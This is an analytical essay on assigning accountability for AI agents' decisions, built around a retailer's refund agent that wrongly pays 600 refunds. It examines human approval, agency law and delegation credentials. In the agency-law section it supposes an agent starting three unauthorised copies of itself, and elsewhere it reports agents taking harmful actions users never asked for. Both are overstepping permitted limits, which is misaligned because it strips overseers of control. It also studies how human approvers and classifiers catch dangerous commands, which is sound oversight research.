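# Who answers for an AI agent's decisions: choosing the unit of ownership

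## What owning a decision means, and what changes when an AI agent acts

Organisations usually control decisions by naming a person who is responsible for them. A bank names the officer who approves a loan, and a hospital names the doctor who signs a prescription. If the decision turns out badly, that person has to explain it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions towards a goal. This arrangement is harder to apply to an agent because it can make thousands of choices after a person gives it one instruction.

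An owner is the named person or office that an organisation makes accountable for something, and the unit of ownership is the thing the organisation assigns to that owner. The traditional unit is the single decision. With agents, lawyers, engineers and regulators have other candidates: the whole task, the written policy behind it, the agent as someone set it up, a class of outcomes, or the argument that the agent was safe enough to run. (Lawyers also use "agent" for a person who acts on another's behalf. The term for that person here is always "legal agent".)

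### Four things inside one approval

A customer returns an $80 kettle to a small shop run by a sole trader. The trader reads the receipt, checks that the purchase is recent enough and hands over the money. This takes two minutes, during which she holds four separate things.

She has responsibility for the work, which means only that she does the reading, checking and paying. She has authority, the power to commit the shop's money without asking anyone. She has accountability, the duty to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. If the kettle came from another shop, she has to explain the missing $80 to her accountant and try to recover it from the customer. She also has liability, the legal duty to pay or be punished, because she is the business and its debts and fines are hers.

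Now she hires a clerk. He takes over the work and some of the authority, perhaps to approve refunds up to $100. Either of them could be accountable, depending on what she tells him he will have to answer for. Liability mostly stays with the shop, since a customer whom the clerk wrongly turns away will normally have a claim against it, not against him. So a single employee is enough to separate work, authority, accountability and liability, with no software involved. One person can now be accountable for work that someone else did, and the business can be liable for a mistake its owner never heard about.

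### One accountable person for each decision

Large organisations deal with this separation by making exactly one person accountable for each decision. Any number of people may do the work or give advice. If nobody were accountable, nobody would have to check the decision, and if two people were, each could assume the other had checked it.

Managers commonly write the rule down as a responsibility chart, also known as a RACI chart after its four letters. R marks whoever is responsible for doing the work, A the person accountable for it, C those whom the others consult first and I those whom they inform afterwards. A row may hold several Rs. It may hold only one A. A retailer whose staff handle refunds by hand might draw up this one:

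| Item | Service clerk | Finance manager | Head of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a single refund | A, R | C | I |
| Write the refund policy | C | A, R | C |
| Release the day's payments | I | C | A, R |

A RACI chart has no letter for authority or liability. Statutes and contracts determine liability regardless of the chart. The lack of a letter for authority is more likely to mislead, because a manager can mark someone as accountable (A) for something that person has no power to stop.

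The chart also requires each row to be an event that a person can notice while there is still time to change it. Its users rarely have to think about this when clerks make the decisions, because a clerk who approves a refund has necessarily looked at it. The standard way of finding fault is to identify an actor, establish a duty and connect its breach to an injury. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that this method assumes human actors, decisions that come one after another, and causes that someone can trace afterwards, and that AI agents break all three assumptions at once. This probably overstates how clear causes are in human organisations, but agents do make decisions faster and in greater numbers because of how they work.

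### How an agent works through a task

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of its state from one turn to the next, makes and carries out plans towards a goal, and changes things outside itself by calling tools or communicating with other agents. A chatbot that answers one question and keeps no record of it is not an agent under this definition.

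The example from here on is a retailer's refund agent. A service clerk opens a case containing the customer's message and the agent's goal, which is an instruction to resolve the case under the refund policy. The AI model inside the agent then drafts a plan: find the order, check the purchase date, check the item against the list of exceptions, work out the amount, pay or refuse, and write to the customer.

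The model then makes tool calls, because it cannot look anything up by itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, and the software around it runs the request against a tool, such as the order-history tool, and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses the result to choose the next step. This loop repeats until the model determines that the case is finished, and the plan may change if an order is missing or a customer has two accounts.

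The main agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, which is another AI agent. The sub-agent reads the order history and reports whether the purchase falls inside the refund window. The main agent acts on that finding without looking at the purchase date itself. The delegation chain is the sequence from the clerk, through the agent and sub-agent, to the result, which is a payment or a refusal, along with a message to the customer.

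An agent makes about 40 sub-decisions in one case, such as which tool to call, which of two orders the customer means, or how to read a date. Almost none of these would have had a row on the old chart. A clerk makes such choices too, without noticing, and nobody thought to assign them to anyone. They were part of the approval, which had an owner.

An organisation can bring a person back into the process by adding a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until someone approves. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has described Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline and then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. In this example, the engineer approves only the deployment, after Claude has made the choices that led up to it.

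People often call such systems "autonomous", but the word has two senses. Engineers mean that the system runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant mean the capacity to set moral law for oneself, and so to be answerable. Medsker and Virmani warn that treating the first sense as the second lets an organisation present the system's autonomous behaviour as a full explanation for a failure, even though people defined its permissions and authorised its use. An agent that is autonomous only in the engineers' sense cannot own a decision, though it can do the work and use authority that someone lends it.

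### How long and how independently agents now work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of task they can complete, using the method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals attempt a large set of mostly software tasks, and the time they take sets each task's length. Each agent tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, updated the measurements in November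 with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot had shown the length of task that leading models complete doubling every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

An agent's horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The horizon doesn't measure volume either. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, a refund takes a clerk a few minutes, so the agent's 3,000 refunds are a short task done 3,000 times. There are too many refunds for the human approver to keep up with, well before task length becomes a problem.

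The measured time horizons are less certain than the rate at which they double. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value behind a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to about 23 hours.

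Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, and agents do worse at it. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's own researchers use agents. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a newsletter account of the study, adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. It also notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to hand over. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026) but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running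 of a finished model.

If agents complete 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, the task length at which they succeed half the time at OpenAI is probably around two hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 177 times the one from Google, which implies about 12 minutes of human work at OpenAI and 9 at Google. These ratios are rough because Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a general index of model ability, and METR did not measure it. But a company that lets an agent spend money cares much more about the 80% figure than the 50% one, and would want a success rate well above 80%.

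AI models still do poorly at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

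None of this has stopped people from delegating. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

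METR found that an agent running GPT-5, an older model, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure came from tasks it failed on every attempt. This bears on who should answer for mistakes, because an agent that misreads one kind of record may misread every record of that kind until somebody stops it, whereas a clerk who misreads one receipt will probably read the next one correctly.

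### The day the date format changed

The refund agent handles 3,000 cases a day and makes about 40 sub-decisions in each. That is 120,000 a day, more than any person could look at. One morning the order-history tool starts returning dates in a new format, and nobody at the retailer notices. The sub-agent keeps reading dates the old way, so it reports some purchases as inside the refund window when they are too old, and the main agent pays. By the end of the day the agent has wrongly paid 600 refunds of $80 each, a loss of $48,000.

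The 600 bad refunds are a fifth of the day's cases. But if each came from one misread date, 600 of the 120,000 sub-decisions were wrong, or 0.5%. The misread dates made the purchases look recent, and the main agent followed the policy for recent purchases.

Six parties are connected to the loss. The service clerk opened the cases and passed them to the agent in batches. The finance manager wrote the refund policy. The engineering lead configured the agent, choosing its model version, instructions, tools and permissions. The head of payments runs the department through which the money left. The model developer, an outside company, trained the AI model. The tool supplier, another outside company, provides the order-history tool and introduced its new date format.

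Medsker and Virmani write that when an agentic system fails, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". The retailer's trouble is closer to the first half of that. It has plenty of people with some connection to the $48,000, and not one of them decided to pay it. Whom it calls to account depends on what it had asked each of them to own:

- A decision is one choice, down to the reading of a single date. On that day this unit yields no owner, because no person made or approved any of the 600 readings.
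- A task is a piece of work that someone hands to the agent with a goal. Its owner is whoever delegated it, here the service clerk.
- A standing policy is the set of written rules and limits on what the agent may do across many tasks. The finance manager wrote the refund rules and would own the result of applying them.
- An agent configuration is the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory that together fix how the agent behaves. The engineering lead put these together, including the connection to the order-history tool.
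- An outcome class is a defined kind of result, whoever or whatever caused it. If the class is wrongful payments, the owner is the head of payments, who may never have heard of the date format.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its owner is the person who signed it before the agent went live, and that could be an executive outside the list of six.

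The model developer and the tool supplier own nothing on this list, because an owner is someone the organisation makes accountable, and the retailer cannot appoint another company's staff. The retailer may be able to recover some of the $48,000 from the tool supplier if their contract required notice of a format change. That would be a matter of liability, though, and someone at the retailer would still have to explain the 600 payments.

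## The view that every decision needs a named person

On the day the date format changed, nobody at the retailer had decided to pay the 600 bad refunds. People who hold the oldest view of accountability would say the retailer's basic mistake was letting money leave without a person approving each payment, and that it should require that approval again.

### Why courts and customers want a name

Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer. She wants someone to hear her side, look at the facts again and change the result. If she sues, the court will want a witness to explain the refusal, since lawyers can't cross-examine a log. Trent (2026) argues in *Don't Blame the Bot* that an agent cannot lose its job, sit in front of a regulator or absorb the cost of a mistake.

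Defenders of this view also share Medsker and Virmani's worry about companies that offer "the agent did it" as a full explanation. An inquiry that accepts this explanation stops just before identifying anyone who could have prevented the loss.

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. If an injured customer is unlikely to recover anything from the developer, it matters more that the company running the agent can name someone who answers for the agent's decisions.

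In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 29 experts answered. Of these, 55% agreed and 17% strongly agreed, for a total of 72%, or 21 people. Another 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that the more people talk as if agents decide, the easier it gets for firms and governments to launder responsibility.

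In their article on the panel, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe advise organisations to "name a human accountable for every decision", because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. They then advise governing the system rather than the agent, so that developers, the company using the agent and the people who set its scope share responsibility. SmarterArticles points out that these two recommendations are in tension.

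Two panellists resisted the statement. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat them that way for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others.

A vote of 29 invited experts is modest evidence, and it doesn't settle what a person should own. Someone can agree that an agent cannot be accountable and still want to hold whoever wrote the refund policy accountable, without naming a person for each refund. The argument from courts doesn't settle it either. A court needs a person to question about the refusal, but that person need not have seen the refusal before it went out.

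Naming a person for each decision only adds something if that person looks at the decision before it takes effect, which takes time. The retailer could, with no effort, write the name of the head of payments beside all 120,000 of the day's sub-decisions, but she would know nothing about any of them. In effect, this is a different view, that one person owns wrongful payments as a class.

### How much reviewing that would take

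Reviewing 120,000 sub-decisions a day at 30 seconds each takes 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Thirty seconds is also little time to work out which of two orders a customer meant.

The retailer could review only the payments. At two minutes each, reviewing 3,000 payments would take 100 hours, or about a day's work for 13 people. The sole trader handled the whole kettle refund in the same two minutes, so checking every payment this carefully would save the retailer little or no staff time over having clerks make the refunds.

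Anthropic has met the same constraint internally. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their agents produced.

An agent's low error rate may not be enough reason for the retailer to skip the review, because each case involves many sub-decisions. Suppose each sub-decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, independent of the others, and any error spoils the case. If *p* is the chance of error in each sub-decision and *n* is the number of sub-decisions, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 40 sub-decisions this is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 3.9%. An agent that is right on 99.9% of sub-decisions would therefore spoil about 118 cases a day. The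 real figure would probably be lower, since some errors are harmless and the agent may catch others later.

The date-format errors had the same cause, which makes them much easier to find than independent errors. A fifth of that day's cases were bad, so a reviewer who opened 20 at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8^20). This would have taken 40 minutes, and one bad refund would have led the reviewer to the rest. Scattered errors don't lead to one another, so someone would have to open nearly every case to find all 118.

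All of this assumes that a reviewer who sees a bad refund will recognise it.

### What people miss when they approve

The best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked its user by default before running a command or changing a file. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Vonk's *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August.

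Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people read the commands, someone has to slip in one they should refuse.

Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the real command in one prompt with an obviously dangerous one. *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, gives the results. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

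The overlap weakens the case for human approval more than the headline figures do. The classifier stopped 800 commands that people let through, and people stopped six that the classifier let through, so adding a human approver after the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

These figures warrant caution because Anthropic released them to justify making the automatic mode the default, and because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. People guarding their own servers may do better. Anthropic also looked at flagged sessions from real accounts, and 华尔街见闻 reports that seriously harmful actions the user had not clearly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with human approval and 2.4% of automatic ones. Those users had real work at stake, but Anthropic did not randomly assign them to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

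A refund reviewer who takes two minutes per case reaches the fiftieth after an hour and 40 minutes. If the retailer's reviewers caught bad refunds at the trial's overall rate, they would have stopped about 82 of the 600. They might have stopped fewer, because a refund with a misread date looks like any other refund and wouldn't alarm a reviewer the way a dangerous command alarms a programmer.

Besides tiredness, there is the problem of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion despite having reason to doubt it. It can affect even people who are paying attention. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested something close to this in a randomised trial. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and judge whether a fictional farming cooperative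 should expand or end an advice programme. Participants had about an hour.

The task involved four analytical choices and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants, who didn't know about the coin flip, followed the agent on 86% of the analytical choices, where chance would give 50%. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent.

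Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that experts accept wrong answers. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants a named person so that a court has someone to question. That person might sincerely say the choice was hers and give good reasons for it without mentioning where the reasons came from.

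The agent's lean on the final recommendation shifted it by only 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, against 61% for always guessing the more common one. The most likely explanation is that the earlier choices had already largely determined the recommendation. A refund reviewer is in a similar position if the screen shows the sub-agent's finding, "inside the refund window", but not the purchase date.

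People are also slow to notice that a reliable system has stopped being reliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for reducing automation bias, didn't help. In the last block, the physicians who did this scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

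This was a small laboratory study of a diagnostic aid, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. But the retailer's situation was similar, because its system had read dates correctly the day before and then went wrong without warning.

The way companies build agents is partly to blame. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so, and that long use of automation erodes the skills users need for checking. Google DeepMind interviewed 12 people about their agents, according to Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026). Ten said they watched their agents to catch errors, but 11 drifted off to other work while waiting.

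### Choosing where the agent must stop

A defender of personal approval can accept all these numbers and reply that the companies asked for too many approvals, and that people would pay more attention to five prompts a day than to fifty. Vonk reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of single prompts but 39% of the plans Claude puts to them. This suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex, though it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because plans may give them more to disagree with.

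On this narrower version of the view, the retailer keeps a checkpoint only where an action is irreversible or the stakes are high. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) proposes a stricter test and asks for live approval only where both are true. Applied to the refund agent, its scheme might look like this:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
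| **Reversible** | The agent acts, and staff can undo it (labelling a case) | The agent acts, and a person reads a summary later (putting a hold on an account) |
| **Hard to reverse** | A written rule decides (paying an $80 refund) | A person approves first (paying a $2,000 refund) |

MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* describes a matrix of risk and ambiguity. Considering ambiguity as well as risk is useful because a large refund with a clear receipt needs less human judgment than a smaller one where the agent has guessed between the customer's two accounts.

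To set its checkpoints, the retailer would first list the actions by which the agent changes something outside itself, such as paying, refusing or writing to the customer. It would place each one in the table and adjust the threshold until a person could review the cases properly. If 30 refunds a day exceed $500 and each needs ten minutes, the reviewing takes five hours, so one person can do it and still have time to open the original receipts. Pipeline Mag describes two studies in which showing people the choices an agent had made unasked led them to defer to it less. This took extra review time or mental effort, which a reviewer can manage for 30 cases but not for 3,000.

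This arrangement would not have stopped any of the bad refunds on the day the date format changed. Each was for $80, below the $500 checkpoint, so the whole $48,000 would still have gone out. Sorting actions one at a time misses small losses that add up to a large one.

The retailer could add a cumulative limit that stops the agent when the day's refunds run $10,000 above normal. If nothing else was unusual that day, the limit would have stopped the agent after about 125 bad refunds, and a person would then have decided whether to let it continue. That is a good decision to give a named person, who would have both time and a reason to be suspicious. But whoever chose the $10,000 figure would have done more to contain the loss than anyone approving refunds. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an essay by the software vendor Unless, argues more generally for boundaries that someone sets in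 advance and the system enforces, with a record of what happens inside them.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Its human-oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

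The Act comes closest to requiring a named person for every decision in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the retailer would have none of these duties for it.

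The Act as passed in 2024 applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to most of these systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Organisations relying on either set of dates should check them against the Act as amended.

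### Decisions a named person can still cover

Personal approval can work when decisions are few and the reviewer can see the evidence behind them and has the time and authority to refuse. Data & Society (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes other ways to oversee an agent, including monitoring it as it works and auditing it afterwards. These methods help people find mistakes, but they don't require anyone to approve each decision.

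At the retailer, a named person could approve refunds above $500, rule on refusals that customers dispute, and decide whether to restart the agent after a halt. That might come to several dozen decisions a day. Nearly all of the 120,000 sub-decisions would still be made without anyone's approval, including the 600 misread dates.

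## The view that whoever delegates the task answers for it

On the view that the task is the unit of ownership, a person who gives an agent a task answers for whatever the agent does in carrying it out, including choices the person never saw. Nobody approved the 600 bad refunds, but a service clerk gave the agent the cases, so someone who holds this view would start with that clerk. The law has long treated people who act through others in roughly this way, and most of the arguments for the view come from the law.

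### Principals and legal agents

In the United States, the standard summary of these rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It isn't a statute, but judges often follow it. It describes a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the legal agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent consents. (Different rules govern officials who delegate public powers.)

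A legal agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the post office would have charged $75. He probably had authority to do so, since the manager stressed the urgency and said nothing about cost.

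The assistant had to interpret his instruction, and the Restatement requires him to do so reasonably. Sometimes he also has to ask for clarification. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents will also need to interpret instructions, because no instruction covers everything. A user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website hasn't said which website, which products or which customers. The instruction "Resolve this case under the refund policy" is much narrower, but it doesn't settle what to do about a customer with two accounts.

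Apparent authority protects outsiders. Suppose the sole trader privately tells her clerk to approve nothing above $100, but the clerk, standing behind her counter, promises $150 to a customer who has no way of knowing about the limit. The promise binds her if her own conduct made it reasonable to think the clerk could make it.

Under the Restatement, a principal is also liable for harm caused by a legal agent if the legal agent had actual authority for the harmful act, or if the principal later endorsed the act or was negligent in choosing, training or supervising the legal agent. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Kolt points out that negligence requires foreseeable harm, and doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

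In return, the legal agent owes the principal loyalty and reasonable care, and must pass on facts the principal would want to know. If the legal agent breaks one of these duties, the principal can try to recover any resulting financial loss from him.

### When a legal agent passes the work on

A legal agent normally can't hand the work to someone else, because the principal chose him to do it. According to Kolt, he may appoint a subagent if the principal's words or conduct give him good reason to believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. The legal agent then answers to the principal for what the subagent does, so a principal with a complaint can go to the person she hired without having to pursue the subagent.

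The clerk may not know that the refund agent uses a sub-agent, but that makes no difference, because the retailer is the principal. If the engineering lead gave the agent a tool for creating sub-agents, the retailer has in effect consented to their use.

Now suppose nobody gave the agent such a tool. It finds the order-history tool slow and writes a script that starts three copies of itself to share the work. Nobody consented to this, and a slow tool is not an emergency when the agent could ask the clerk, who is sitting at a screen. A human legal agent who did the same would have exceeded his authority and might have to pay for any loss his helpers caused.

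An AI agent can't compensate anyone for a loss, so the responsibility that a human intermediary would have carried falls to whoever delegated the task. The delegator is worse off than an ordinary principal because they answer for the sub-agents' work and have no human intermediary to hold responsible. Longer chains of sub-agents make it even harder to find out what went wrong.

The consent rule also needs rewording for software because it depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes, and Kolt notes that saying what an AI agent "believes" is difficult and controversial. The retailer would do better to write down whether the agent may create sub-agents and what they may access. Kolt also asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that created it or to the human principal as well. This matters a good deal at the retailer because no person saw the purchase dates behind the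 sub-agent's findings.

### Why the task is an attractive unit

Handing over a task is a deliberate act at a known time, and an organisation can usually find out who did it. The same is true of almost no sub-decision. There are also far fewer tasks than sub-decisions. If the clerk passes on cases in batches of 100, the day's 120,000 sub-decisions belong to just 30 tasks.

The delegator also chose the goal, gains from the work and can limit what the agent may do. Kolt cites the legal scholar Paula Dalley, who says agency law is founded on the principle that someone who chooses to do business through a legal agent must bear the foreseeable consequences. Desai and Riedl give a commercial reason for holding principals to what their legal agents do. If principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the bad ones, outsiders could never rely on a legal agent. Customers would have the same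 reason to distrust the refund agent if the retailer honoured the agent's promises only when they were cheap.

Excusing the delegator whenever an agent acted independently would also create a bad incentive. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects that a principal's liability for a legal agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. If courts applied that rule to AI agents, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. Making the delegator answer in every case removes this incentive.

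I find no better fit for the view than skilled work that one person hands over and takes back.

 

An OpenAI researcher who gives an agent a two-hour coding task knows what counts as success, can read and run the result, and can decline to use it. If the researcher uses bad code without testing it, most people would think it fair to ask the researcher why.

### A signed record of who authorised what

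Holding delegators to account requires a record of what they delegated. Agents often work through a person's ordinary login, which carries no information about the agent's limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that uses a doctor's login to a telemedicine portal. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as the doctor and includes a video assessment in the records it sends. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end.

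The proposal, authenticated delegation, extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one service through another or give an app access to their calendar. It uses three digital records, called tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. Each is digitally signed so that other systems can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it.

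The refund agent's credential for one batch might look like this:

| Part of the credential | Entry |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | The service clerk, whose identity the retailer's login system has confirmed |
| Agent-ID token | The refund agent and its version, with a note that it can't read photographs |
| Delegation token: task | Resolve these 100 cases under the refund policy |
| Delegation token: access | Read the order history, pay refunds to the original card, write to these customers |
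| Delegation token: limits | No refund above $500 without a person's approval |
| Delegation token: sub-agents | May read the order history, but may not pay or write to anyone |
| Delegation token: validity | Until the end of the shift, or until the clerk cancels it |
| Delegation token: log | The address where each system records what the agent did |

The clerk logs in and signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two. The agent's details could come from a register the retailer keeps. When the agent requests an $80 payment, the payment system checks the signatures and expiry time, and compares the request with the limits. If the agent requests $600 without approval, the payment system rejects the request, regardless of the model's output on the case.

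The sub-agent receives a narrower credential covering only the order history. In South and colleagues' scheme, an agent receiving work can send back a structured statement of what it believes it is allowed to do, for the user or the first agent to approve. The three unapproved copies from the earlier example would have no credentials of their own. They could still do damage if the main agent shared its credential with them, so the systems would also have to check which agent was presenting it.

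South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources, and recommend enforcing the limits on resources. An ordinary program can check whether an agent has write access to a database, but it can't reliably check whether the agent has resolved a case "under the refund policy". They suggest that an AI model could translate a user's plain-language limits into exact permissions for the user to review. They concede that users may miss errors in the translation, and that frequent requests for permission lead to approval fatigue.

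All 600 bad refunds would have passed these checks. The clerk and the agent were genuine, each payment was for $80, and the money went to the original card. The credential would have proved who authorised the agent to pay refunds, but not whether the purchase dates were right.

### What the Air Canada case decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its software's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy, set out elsewhere on its website, didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

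Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

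The airline's argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the advice, since apparent authority exists to protect customers in Moffatt's position. But the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer like any other text the airline had published, so it didn't need agency law to reach its result.

The ruling supports making the company pay, but it gives little help in choosing an owner inside the company. No employee delegated that conversation, because Moffatt started it himself. Similarly, if the retailer let customers' messages open cases automatically, no clerk would have delegated the task to the refund agent, so there would be no clerk to hold to account.

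Small-claims rulings like this one don't bind other courts, and later decisions have mostly addressed related questions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The judge accepted that Workday, rather than its software, could be the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to its tools.

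A delegator's permission may not be enough when the owner of a website objects. Desai and Riedl note that in March 2026 a US court granted a preliminary injunction barring the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon's site. Users had asked the agent to shop for them, but Perplexity had concealed that it was using the agent there. That ruling could still change.

### An AI agent owes its principal nothing

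Agency law assumes that a legal agent can hold rights and owe duties, and the Restatement limits the role to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can. An AI agent can't, and Desai and Riedl add that software can't consent to the relationship or worry about being sued.

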